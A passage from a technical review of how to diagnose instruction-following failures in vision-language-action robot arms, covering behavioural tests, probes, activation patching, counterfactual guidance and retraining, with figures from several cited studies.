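Most single results fit several explanations for the blue cylinder failure. A probe that recovers the cube's colour, for example, fits five of the six. The experimenter therefore reaches a diagnosis by comparing all the results with those that each explanation predicts.

### A decision table

The table covers all six arrangements of the red cube, blue cylinder and green ball. The experimenter fitted the target-position probe to words the arm follows. For the last column, the experimenter copies the activations at the word "red" into a trial whose instruction contains "green".

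| Explanation | Choice after "red" | Instruction swaps | Probes | Discrimination test | "Red" copied into a "green" trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm cannot perceive the colour | No consistent preference for the cube | No redirection by colour | Attribute probe fails | Fails | No reliable move to the cube |
| Scene default | The default object or place | No redirection | Attribute probe succeeds; target-position probe may pick the cube | Passes where the default is absent | No change |
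| "Red" tied to cylinders | The cylinder, wherever it stands | "Green" redirects the arm; an invented word does not favour cylinders | Attribute probe succeeds; target-position probe usually picks the cylinder | Passes | The arm goes to the cylinder |
| "Red" tied to the left | Whatever stands on the left | "Green" redirects the arm; an invented word does not favour the left | Attribute probe succeeds; target-position probe may pick the left-hand object | Passes | The arm goes left |
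| "Red" never learned | Same as after an invented word | "Green" redirects the arm | Attribute probe succeeds; target-position probe fails for "red" | Passes | Same as after an invented word |
| Faulty execution | The arm heads for the cube but lifts something else | Every swap redirects the approach | All succeed | Passes if scored by approach | The arm heads for the cube |

The copying in the last column is called activation patching. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applied it to the VLAs π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. In one set-up, the researchers copied activations from a "pick up the banana" episode into a "pick up the apple" episode in which the two fruits had swapped places. Activations at the noun in the early to middle layers determined which object the arm went for, while activations at later text tokens in the middle to late layers determined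 where it reached.

They measured the effect of each patch as

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²,

where τ_o is the arm's original path, τ_patch its path after the patch, and τ_ref its path when the instruction itself names the other object. E is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the reference and 1 if it moves it all the way. For the misbound arm, τ_o would be the path to the ball after "green" and τ_ref the path to the cylinder after "red". The layers at which E is high would show where in the network the word's activations still determine the choice.

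### What goes wrong when a test is missing

Each behavioural test separates at least one pair of explanations that the others can leave together.

| Missing test | Explanations that look alike | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction swaps | Scene default; "red" tied to cylinders | The arm takes the cylinder after "red" in both cases |
| Moving the objects | "Red" tied to cylinders; "red" tied to the left | The cylinder stands on the left |
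| Invented word | "Red" never learned; "red" tied to cylinders | The arm may take the cylinder whenever it has nothing else to go on |
| Discrimination test | "Red" tied to cylinders; colour not perceived | Each colour in the scene belongs to one shape |
| Record of the approach | Faulty execution; "red" tied to cylinders | The cylinder ends up in the gripper in both cases |

The discrimination test is needed even when an arm follows "green", because the green object is also the only ball. An arm that saw everything in grey could have learned that "green" means balls and "red" means cylinders, and it would produce the same choice table as an arm that sees colour and has misbound one word.

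The probes and the patching help interpret failures and locate faults, but neither is needed to tell apart any two diagnoses in this table. If the arm fails a discrimination test, an attribute probe can suggest whether the colour is missing from the network or present but unused. Patching can suggest whether the wrong choice arises in the backbone or in the action layers, which helps in deciding what to retrain.

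### Running the cheap tests first

Checking that the new instruction reaches the model takes almost no effort. Chen and colleagues found that the released code for LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes tasks and scenes in LIBERO, took the instruction from a file name. The model therefore received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task, so even a model that followed instructions perfectly would have failed. This error may have lowered the LIBERO-PRO paper's scores for changed tasks.

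After correcting the code, Chen and colleagues also ran a scripted controller that read the target from the delivered instruction and knew every object's exact position. It completed 90 of 100 trials with changed LIBERO-Object tasks, while π0.5 completed 11.0% of such trials. The controller's success means that neither lost instructions nor impossible tasks can explain most of π0.5's failures.

The swaps come next because they need no access to the network. Testing each of three words ("red", "green" and an invented word) 20 times in each of six arrangements takes 360 trials. In the robot trials of *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, π0.5 typically needed about 35 seconds for a successful tabletop task. At that speed, the trials would take three and a half hours, plus the time to reset the table.

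The result of the instruction swaps determines the next test. If every instruction leads to the same object, the experimenter can remove that object and see whether the arm then follows the instructions. If only "red" leads to the wrong object, the next test should use blocks that differ only in colour. An attribute probe can come earlier if the experimenter has the network's weights and the robot is slow, because the probe needs only pictures of the table. Interventions come last because they require several controls and changes to the model's code.

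### The red block, with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The arm has fetched a lone red cube from every position without trouble. The experimenter runs 120 trials per instruction, 20 in each arrangement, and records the first object the arm heads for.

| Instruction | Red cube | Blue cylinder | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red block" | 24 | 84 | 12 |
| "Pick up the green block" | 9 | 9 | 102 |
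| Empty | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Faulty execution is unlikely, because the arm heads for the cylinder from the start. A scene default can't explain the table either, because the words affect which object the arm takes: the ball's share rises from 10% after "red" to 85% after "green". If the arm had tied "red" to the left, it would have taken each object 40 times over the six arrangements, but it took the cylinder 84 times.

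If "red" meant nothing to the arm, its row should resemble the row for the empty instruction. A chi-squared test that treats the trials as independent gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million for a difference this large. The experimenter should confirm this result with an invented word. They should also break down the empty-instruction trials by position, because an arm that always goes left without an instruction would produce the same even split.

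Two explanations remain. Either the arm sees colour and training tied "red" to cylinders, or it can't see colour and has learned a shape for each colour word. The "red" row gives slight evidence that the arm sees colour, since it takes the cube 24 times and the ball 12 times. But a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time by chance.

The experimenter then replaces the three blocks with a red cylinder and a blue cylinder, places each on either side equally often, and gives the "red" instruction 120 more times. Suppose the arm takes the red cylinder in 114 trials. It must then be able to perceive the colour, and it must still associate "red" with that colour. In the first scene, shape outweighed colour. The arm's behaviour counts as misbinding because it consistently follows the wrong feature in response to "red" when shape and colour conflict, even though it has also kept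 the correct meaning.

If the arm takes the red cylinder in only 60 trials and splits its choices evenly on each side, "red" appears to have no colour meaning for it. This result doesn't show whether the arm can see the colour difference, so the experimenter can offer a red and a green cylinder and ask for the green one. If the arm succeeds, it can act on the difference, and the diagnosis is misbinding. If it fails, the arm may have bound "green" to balls, so the experimenter has to teach it a new word for one of the cylinders before concluding that it can't see the difference.

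A rough calculation helps to interpret results between 60 and 114. Suppose the arm follows a single influence in each trial. The first "red" row then breaks down into 36 random choices, 12 for each object, plus 72 choices by shape and 12 by colour. With two cylinders, half of the random choices and half of the shape choices would be correct by chance, along with all 12 colour choices, for a total of 66. A result of 114 is far too high for this account and suggests that the arm routinely uses colour to choose between objects of the same shape. A result of 60 is not reliably different from 66, so the arm may still use colour occasionally.

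An intervention should also give different results under the two diagnoses. If the experimenter removes the direction that encodes shape and repeats the first scene, an arm that still links "red" to colour should turn to the cube, while an arm that links "red" only to shape should choose more or less at random.

### A published case: new instruction, old target

Jiang and colleagues combined swaps, probes and measurements of attention in the same models. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world action models, LingBot-VA and FastWAM. LingBot-VA predicts future images as it acts, while FastWAM learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it acts. In the swaps, the new instruction always named another object the robot could see and reach. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model went for an object and completed the task with it.

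| Setting | Model | Went for old target | Went for named object | Completed with old target | Completed with named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
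| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |

Of the six explanations, a scene default fits the results best. Faulty execution doesn't explain them, because the arms headed for the old target and usually completed the task with it. A few misbound names don't explain them either. Each scene had five alternative targets, and if training had attached their names to various wrong features, the arms should have gone to several different wrong objects. Instead, in LIBERO-Object, the old target and the named object together account for at least 97.8% of trials in every model.

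These proportions also bear on the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Their copy of π0.5 mostly went to where the named object had stood in training, a place that a third object occupied in their test scenes. If Jiang and colleagues' copy had behaved the same way, it should have gone for a third object fairly often, but it did so in at most 0.5% of trials. It therefore seems to have followed the scene more closely than Zhang and colleagues' copy did. Some of its 13.0% of correct choices may have been of objects that happened to stand where they had stood in training.

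Models that show a scene default in one setting may still use language in others. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence, and counted how often the models still completed the original task. Their tests included RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Each cell below gives the success rates with the normal instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order.

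| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2, 96.6, 64.9 | 98.0, 81.5, 11.7 | 72.8, 60.3, 48.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5, 94.4, 52.8 | 97.5, 75.2, 4.0 | 69.5, 58.2, 48.4 |
| FastWAM | 100.0, 92.6, 87.0 | 97.0, 49.0, 4.8 | 91.9, 81.6, 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6, 83.4, 49.2 | 97.2, 61.4, 12.0 | 92.9, 82.6, 59.6 |

On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, replacing the instruction with a random sentence nearly eliminated success. A finding that a model defaults to the task the scene suggests therefore applies only to the kind of scene in which it was tested.

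Jiang and colleagues also applied each model's output layers to its intermediate activations and measured how far the predicted movement shifted when the instruction changed. Random sentences shifted it most, followed by names of other visible objects and then names of absent ones. This order could mean that the models connect names with what they see, or that names from the training tasks have a stronger effect because they are familiar. The analysis used one successful episode per model and did not test whether the movement shifted towards the named object.

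### What the internal evidence adds

Jiang and colleagues fitted probes to the average activation of the instruction tokens. These probes identified the named object almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning on the robot's tasks. The researchers used 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 on the physical robot.

All the instructions had the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the target's name varied. Because these are word probes, the result supports only the claim that the word is still encoded while the scene determines the choice. It can't show whether a default choice overrides a name the arm understands correctly, or prevails because the arm never learned what the name means.

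Jiang and colleagues used attention analysis to estimate how much each type of input contributed to the action tokens, and they describe the contribution of instruction tokens as weak. In π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the physical robot. In GR00T N1.7, they supplied 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 13.5% on the physical robot.

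The shares are a poor guide to the influence of the words, though. On RoboTwin 2.0, where the share was 1.7%, giving π0.5 a random sentence as its instruction cut its success by about a third. On the LIBERO-Long tasks, where the share was above 25%, doing so cut success by only 15%. The measure also attributes to the image tokens any information they have taken from the instruction, and this indirect route is important in π0.5.

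They also give an example in which the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the object name's tokens in π0.5 kept attending to the tomato sauce in the image, which the arm then picked up. This case may be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues measured attention in five scenes with changed instructions and found that the name attended to the requested object 4.5 times as strongly as to the average image patch, while the location of the scene's usual target received only average attention. BBQ sauce was an exception in their data too, because in all ten frames they tested, another object's name attended to it more strongly than its own name did.

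The remaining evidence concerns how fine-tuning reorganised the activations. In two-dimensional maps of π0.5's instruction activations, the base model's points clustered by named target. After fine-tuning, those from the middle layers clustered by scene. Jiang and colleagues then broke the activations down into 12 components shared by the two versions and calculated

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T and U_target = R²_ST − R²_S.

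R²_S, R²_T and R²_ST are the shares of a component's variation explained by the scene, the target, and both together. U_scene is the share the scene explains beyond the target, and U_target is the share the target explains beyond the scene. Fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onwards.

This fits a scene default but doesn't establish the cause. The measures are shares of variation, so the target's share would fall if fine-tuning added information about the scene, even if the signal for the target stayed as strong as before. Comparing this model with one fine-tuned on several instructions per scene would help test the explanation. If the second model followed instructions well and its activations had also reorganised around scenes, the shift could not explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues say that their attention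 and representation results do not establish a causal mechanism.

Interventions in the same two model families supply some of the missing causal evidence. In LIBERO-Object scenes, Chen and colleagues replaced what the action layers receive from the backbone with information computed from another task's first image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials with π0.5 and 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7, compared with none of 200 in either control. It never completed the other task. Because the replacement included the other task's image, this experiment does not isolate the effect of the words. For π0.5, they also kept the image fixed and replaced the instruction at a single step. The predicted movement shifted towards the new task's demonstrated path (average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks).

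To complete the diagnosis of their four models, Jiang and colleagues would need a choice table with a row for each name, a target-position probe, and a test of whether the models can pick out the named objects once the old target is gone. Their results do not rule out that a model confuses some of the objects.

### When several causes act together

An agent can have more than one of these faults. When Chen and colleagues sorted 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions, the outcomes varied widely between task groups.

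| Task group | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of tasks | Correct or nearly correct | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |

The arm's behavior also depended on the kind of change. When the researchers changed several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction at once, the arm carried out another trained task in 21 of 30 trials. When they changed the destination in LIBERO-Spatial, it kept to the original task in all 30. A single verdict on the 381 trials would hide these differences.

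Two causes can compete within one trial. In π0.5, the instruction reaches the action tokens both directly and through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object in 200 episodes and blocked one or both of these routes.

| Blocked route | Gripper closed on moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Instruction to image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
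| Instruction to action tokens | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count for the moved object excludes objects that stood in another task's training place, so the number of completions can exceed it. The arm reached the moved object more than twice as often when the direct route was blocked, and never when the image route was blocked. The same name therefore directs the arm both towards the object in the image and towards the object's place in training. In familiar scenes the object is in that place, and the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route.

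To test whether the direct route carries the remembered place, they hid the instruction from the image tokens and let the action tokens read a different object's instruction. In a scene with orange juice as the target, all 50 episodes then ended at the other object's training place, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens read no instruction. This resembles the diagnosis from 114 correct choices in the invented example, that the correct meaning is present but another association usually outweighs it.

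The balance of causes differs between objects. After a change of position, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 episodes and the BBQ sauce in none. The soup's name drew attention to the soup, but the name "BBQ sauce" barely picked out the sauce, and strengthening the image route did not help with the sauce. The soup failures look like a remembered place overriding a correct link between word and object, while the BBQ sauce failures look more like a missing link. Averaging the two results would therefore misdescribe both objects.

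Sorting failures by hand doesn't always separate their causes. *APT* (2026), a study of training the action expert before joining it to the rest of the model, reports that π0.5 failed all 20 trials that required a chain of tasks. In 12, it did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in 8 it chose the wrong target within the right task. In other trials, π0.5 confused a grape with an eggplant of similar colour. *APT* calls this weak grounding, but poor perception could produce the same mistake, so a discrimination test is needed to tell the two apart.

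### Goal, habit or missing capability

The invented arm that chooses correctly in 114 of 120 trials can act on "red" as a colour. Its failure in the first scene is closer to goal misgeneralization, because it competently pursues the wrong object. An arm that can't distinguish the cylinders has a capability failure. The arm that sees the colours but doesn't link "red" to either of them falls between the two, because the knowledge it lacks also defines what it should pursue.

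A scene default, where the arm takes the same object whatever the instruction, is harder to classify. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes that goals control behaviour rationally, even overriding behaviour that isn't rational, and that they combine systematically with other goals and with new knowledge. Habits may lack the first property. By this standard, even if the arm moves smoothly, its behaviour looks more like the result of a habit than of a goal.

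An experimenter can test the second property by using "red" in new instructions. Suppose "push the red block" and "put the red block in the bowl" both send the arm to a cylinder, which it then pushes or lifts as instructed. The wrong meaning of "red" then combines with the rest of the sentence, as a goal would. If only "pick up the red block" sends the arm to the cylinder, the arm may have learned one response to one sentence.

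π0.5 after a change of position has features of both. It usually returns to a remembered place, which resembles a habit. But blocking the direct route raised completed tasks from 15 to 81 of 200 without any retraining, so in many of the failed episodes the arm already had the skill to do what the instruction asked. A report that called this simply a capability failure would be misleading.

### Can a network's internals reveal its goal?

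*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that an agent's goals can't be identified objectively. One reason is multiple realizability: different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and even a single system may contain several algorithms for it. If so, there is no particular internal pattern for "fetch the cylinder" that a probe could detect.

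The researchers tested this by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two synthetic classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both types of classifier performed at chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, though they acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifiers.

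The experiment is a hard case for probing because it compares the weights of separately trained networks, which can differ greatly even when the networks behave identically. For instance, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight matrices but not its output. A diagnosis of the robot arm compares one trained network's activations across scenes and instructions, so the probe only needs to find a pattern that is consistent within that network.

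The objection does count against transferring a probe from one robot to another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* found that MolmoAct2 stored the target's location at text tokens after the instruction, while π0.5 also stored it at image tokens. Probing only the text tokens could therefore miss part of what π0.5 uses. But all three models in the study passed most of the relevant information to the action expert through a narrow band of middle to late layers, so different realizations can share a structure worth studying. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) similarly argues that accepting multiple realizability does not make neuroscience or neural network models irrelevant to psychology.

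If a network has several routes to the same choice, the experimenter may also find one and overlook the others, so it makes sense to check internal findings against behaviour. Grant and colleagues count a feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect through activation injection and in full robot episodes. By that standard, removing or strengthening a direction that seems to encode "cylinder" should change which block the misbound arm fetches in every arrangement.

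Rajcic and Søgaard raise the further difficulty that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. The mouse's internal state alone would not then determine whether its goal is cheese. Similarly, the arm's network may mark a cylinder as the target without representing that people use "red" for a colour. The diagnosis avoids part of this problem by taking the correct meaning from the instruction's author, so it only needs to establish which perceived feature determines the arm's choice.

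The 84 choices don't settle exactly how to describe that feature. They fit both "tall block" and "block with a flat top and a curved side" as meanings of "cylinder". Testing with a short, wide cylinder and a tall box would distinguish between some such descriptions, but new scenes can always reveal finer distinctions. The experimenter has to decide which distinctions matter for the robot's work and test those.

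## Checking a diagnosis by the repair that works

A diagnosis predicts which repairs should work, so trying a repair also tests the diagnosis. If training tied "red" to cylinders, a lesson about that one word should correct the arm's behavior. If the arm follows a scene default, the same lesson may also help, but for a different reason.

A successful repair can be weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the same repair may fix several different faults. If an experimenter adds demonstrations of the arm fetching a red cube on the instruction "pick up the red block", with a blue cylinder nearby, these would correct a misbound "red", teach an unlearned one, weaken a scene default of taking the cylinder and give the arm practice at grasping cubes. How strongly success supports one diagnosis over another depends on how likely the repair was to work under each. If it works 90% of the time for a misbound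 word and 80% of the time for a scene default, success multiplies the odds of misbinding over a scene default by only about 1.1. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it multiplies them by 9.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues developed alongside LIBERO-CF, leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. Whenever the arm needs a new movement, the method makes two predictions from the same image, a_cond with the instruction and a_uncond without it. The difference estimates the instruction's effect. The arm then executes

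a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond),

where ω is the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 the arm behaves as usual, and above 1 the instruction's effect is exaggerated. Suppose the arm would move 6 cm left without an instruction, towards the cylinder, and only 1 cm left when told "red". The instruction has shifted the movement 5 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the shift becomes 7.5 cm and the arm moves 1.5 cm right, towards the cube.

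The training-free variant gets the prediction without an instruction by running the same VLA with the language input removed. The other variant trains a separate vision-action model on the same demonstrations without their instructions. For LIBERO, this training took about three hours on eight H100 processors. The table shows the averages for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Share of trials in which π0.5 | No guidance | Training-free | Separate model |
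|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the named object | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| Touched the old target | 65.6% | 59.8% | 52.2% |
| Completed the new task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| Completed the old task | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

With the separate model, completions of the old task fell by 24.7 percentage points, but those of the new task rose by only 8.5. So in many trials, guidance disrupted the old behaviour without producing the right one. Fang and colleagues also found that very strong guidance makes the arm less accurate.

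### What guidance should do to a misbound word

Guidance strengthens whatever effect the word has, right or wrong. To see what follows, let t be the instructed target, r its rival, w the word and s the scene. Fang and colleagues motivate their method with Bayes' rule, and the same reasoning applied to a choice between two objects gives

log odds of choosing t over r = B + ωL,

where B = log[P(t | s) / P(r | s)] is the preference that comes from the scene alone, and L = log[P(w | t, s) / P(w | r, s)] measures how much better the word fits the target than the rival, as the agent has learned it. Raising ω helps only if L is positive. The table works this out for invented values of B and L.

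| Fault | B | L | Takes target at ω = 1 | At ω = 1.5 | At ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene default outweighs a correctly bound word | −2 | 1.5 | 38% | 56% | 92% |
| Word never learned | −2 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Word tied to the rival's shape | 0 | −1.5 | 18% | 10% | 1% |

Guidance should therefore correct the first fault, have no effect on the second and make the third worse. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this prediction on a word known to be misbound. The prediction is also approximate, because the method extrapolates movements rather than probabilities. An arm that links "red" to both colour and shape would get worse when colour and shape conflict and better when it chooses between two cylinders.

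Fang and colleagues recorded which object π0.5 attempted in their trials on a physical arm, which allows a partial check. In the two scenes below, the well-practised targets were the tape and the middle cup. They ran each instruction ten times with guidance and ten times without.

| Instruction | Attempts without guidance | Attempts with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mustard" | Mustard 6, tape 3, Pringles 1 | Mustard 10 |
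| "Pick up the pringles" | Pringles 8, mustard 2 | Pringles 10 |
| "Pick up the cup on the left" | Left 2, middle 8 | Left 3, middle 7 |
| "Pick up the cup on the right" | Right 3, middle 7 | Right 4, middle 5, left 1 |

For mustard and Pringles together, correct choices rose from 14 to 20 out of 20, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The model evidently had the right link for both names, but something else had sometimes outweighed it. For the cups, correct choices rose from 5 to 7 out of 20, which is well within chance. An increase fits a strong default to the middle cup, but the trials can't confirm that default.

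A related experiment varied the number of demonstrations for the less familiar tasks. With none, guidance raised completions of "put the cup on the plate" from 3 to 8 out of 10, but completions of the tasks for the left cup, the right cup and the basket stayed at zero. With one demonstration each, guidance raised the combined completions of those three tasks from 6 to 13 out of 30. So guidance can only strengthen something the agent has already partly learned. Before the demonstrations, the agent could have lacked either the link between word and object or the skill itself, since Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't create an absent skill.

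For a diagnosis of "red", the reference prediction should come from the same sentence with an invented word in place of "red", since some VLAs barely act on an empty prompt. Both predictions should start from the same random noise, so that chance variation isn't amplified along with the word's effect.

### Preserving vision and contrasting two instructions

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, used a similar contrast between two full instructions. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as "put green mug on plate", then changed the colour, object or position in the instruction. They distinguish "concept lock-in", in which the arm keeps choosing the trained object, from "spatial lock-in", in which it keeps going to the trained place.

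DeLock has two parts. During fine-tuning, a penalty proportional to ‖θ_v − θ_v^pre‖² keeps the vision encoder's weights θ_v close to their values before fine-tuning. During use, guidance subtracts the prediction for the trained instruction from the prediction for the new one and amplifies the difference each time the action expert refines the movement. The table shows total successes with new instructions for versions with one or both parts.

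| Version | Changed object or colour (3 tasks) | Changed position (3 tasks) | Changed door label and position (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision penalty only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Guidance only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Both | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |

For objects and colours, protecting the vision encoder was nearly enough, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to perceive the difference or connect it to the words. For positions, neither part of the repair worked alone. This is consistent with a default outweighing a correct link between word and position, since guidance would have nothing to amplify if fine-tuning had destroyed that link. But the demonstrations also differed between the two groups of tasks. Those for objects and colours varied where the target stood, while those for positions always led to the same place,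 so the model had a stronger habit to overcome in the position tasks.

Subtracting the trained instruction gives an ambiguous result when there are only two options, because an arm pushed away from the left plate may reach the one on the right even if the agent doesn't understand the word "right". Huang and colleagues checked this by changing the new instruction to "put mug on write plate". The arm went back to the left plate, which suggests that the push alone was not enough. They don't report how many trials they ran. A third plate would make the test stricter, because the arm could then identify the correct plate only from the meaning of the word.

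### New instructions for old scenes

Retraining can also weaken a scene default if the training examples pair the same scene with different instructions and movements. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) created such examples in *CAST* without collecting new demonstrations. They split recorded robot trajectories into basic commands such as "turn left" and "go forward". At the points between commands, a vision-language model generated other instructions that the robot could have followed, each with a matching basic command. A simpler network, trained only to carry out basic commands, then generated a short movement for each new instruction.

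The method aims to increase I(a; ℓ | o), the information that the instruction ℓ provides about the action a once the image o is known. If c is the basic command, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

The first term on the right grows when one image appears with many different commands, and the second shrinks when each instruction implies a single command. Human judges rated only about 70% of the new instruction labels correct.

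Glossop and colleagues compared five systems in 645 navigation trials. Adding up their per-prompt results, the model trained with the new labels succeeded in 68 of 135 trials, and an otherwise identical model trained without them succeeded in 23 of 135. The gap is about 33 percentage points, larger than the 27 they state. However, the retrained model did worse when told to pass to the left or right of a pillar, succeeding in two of ten trials, while the model without the new labels succeeded in all ten.

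They also ran 120 manipulation trials with distracting objects on the table, ten per instruction for each model.

| Instruction | Without new labels | With new labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mushroom" | 3 | 5 |
| "Reach for the carrot" | 8 | 9 |
| "Pick up the frog" | 0 | 4 |
| "Put the mushroom in the pot" | 0 | 8 |
| "Put the mushroom on the cloth" | 0 | 2 |
| "Put the mushroom on the plate" | 8 | 4 |
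| Total | 19 | 32 |

The published total for the retrained model is 35, but its rows add up to 32. In the last three rows, the first model seems to have defaulted to the plate, and retraining with the new labels seems to have made this less common. That would explain why the first model failed with the pot and cloth but scored high with the plate, and why the plate score then fell. However, Glossop and colleagues describe the first model as often wavering between options, and the table doesn't record where the mushroom went after a failure. The method also relabelled everything at once, so the gains could have come from the model learning words it had never learned properly.

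In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) made new tasks for fixed LIBERO layouts and collected scripted demonstrations of them. Before training on these demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on 59 new ones. It failed all 260 trials in which only the object's destination changed.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
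| 1 original and 5 new | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 40 original and 5 new | The same 5 tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The same 16 tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 40 original and 16 new | The same 16 tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The abstract gives the first starting figure as 0%. Although the rise to 90% is the most impressive result in the table, it is the least informative for a diagnosis. Hou and Zhao attribute it to memorization, and training on one task may have replaced the old scene default with a new one. An experimenter can test this by giving the retrained arm the original instruction in the same scene. If the arm now performs the new task under both instructions, it hasn't learned to use the words.

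Even 28% is weaker evidence than it seems, because an arm that ignores the words could average up to 20% on the five new tasks if they share a layout, as appears likely. With ten trials per task, an arm averaging 20% would score 28% or more about 11% of the time. Performance on all 59 new tasks hardly changed after the two larger training runs that included the original tasks, at 22.8% and 20.4%.

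Chen and colleagues varied the scene instead of the instruction. Their training pairs the same instruction with two visibly different scenes that require different movements, which should weaken a link between a word and a place. In simulation, this training raised π0.5's average success after objects swapped positions from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the added scenes. Training on both members of each pair in the same update added another 2 to 5 percentage points in three of the four task groups. On a physical arm, success in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. Each main model was trained on 400 demonstrations in total, so the number of demonstrations can't explain the increase.

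Two kinds of training data could help tell a scene default from a word tied to a place. The experimenter would train one copy of the arm with several instructions per scene and another with several scenes per instruction, using equal numbers of demonstrations. Varying the instructions should do more to correct a scene default, and varying the scenes should do more to correct a word tied to a place. Neither result would be conclusive alone, since any varied data may help a little with both faults.

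### Relabelling one word

A more specific repair changes only the examples for "red". The experimenter records demonstrations in which the arm fetches the red cube from beside the blue cylinder, then trains two copies of the arm on the same images and movements, one with "red" in the instruction and the other with an invented word. Both copies then repeat the full choice table in new arrangements.

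| Instruction in the added demonstrations | If "red" is misbound | If the arm follows a scene default |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red block" | The "red" row improves and the others stay the same | The cylinder loses ground in several rows |
| The same sentence with an invented word | The "red" row stays largely the same | The cylinder loses ground in several rows |

The second copy is the essential control. If it improves on "red" as much as the first, the improvement came from the movements, not the corrected label. An unlearned "red" would give much the same result as a misbound one, so the invented-word row from before the repair is still needed to tell them apart. Related words may change along with "red", so the table should include "scarlet" as well as "green".

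An experimenter could also use the same procedure to create a fault on purpose, by training one copy with only red cylinders and another with red blocks of every shape, then using cue-conflict scenes to confirm that the first copy has misbound the word. The first copy could then be used for the missing test of guidance. As ω rises, guidance should send that copy to the blue cylinder more often.

### Redistributing attention and rewording the instruction

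Guidance amplifies the instruction's effect on the final movement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to strengthen that effect earlier, inside the network. Their attention recalibration method finds "sink" tokens, which have extreme activations and draw attention regardless of content. In selected attention heads, it reduces the weight on sink tokens in the text to 60% and shares the freed attention among the other text tokens in proportion to what they already receive. The method was meant to counter a bias towards vision, but the published formula leaves the image's total share of attention unchanged.

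The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Goal before and after recalibration. For the contradictory instructions from ICBench, a lower rate is the intended result.

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.8% → 95.6% | 97.6% → 96.4% | 98.0% → 98.2% |
| Wrong attribute for the object | 90.2% → 46.4% | 93.8% → 90.2% | 97.8% → 66.4% |
| Impossible spatial relation | 76.4% → 36.4% | 93.6% → 96.2% | 90.2% → 58.4% |

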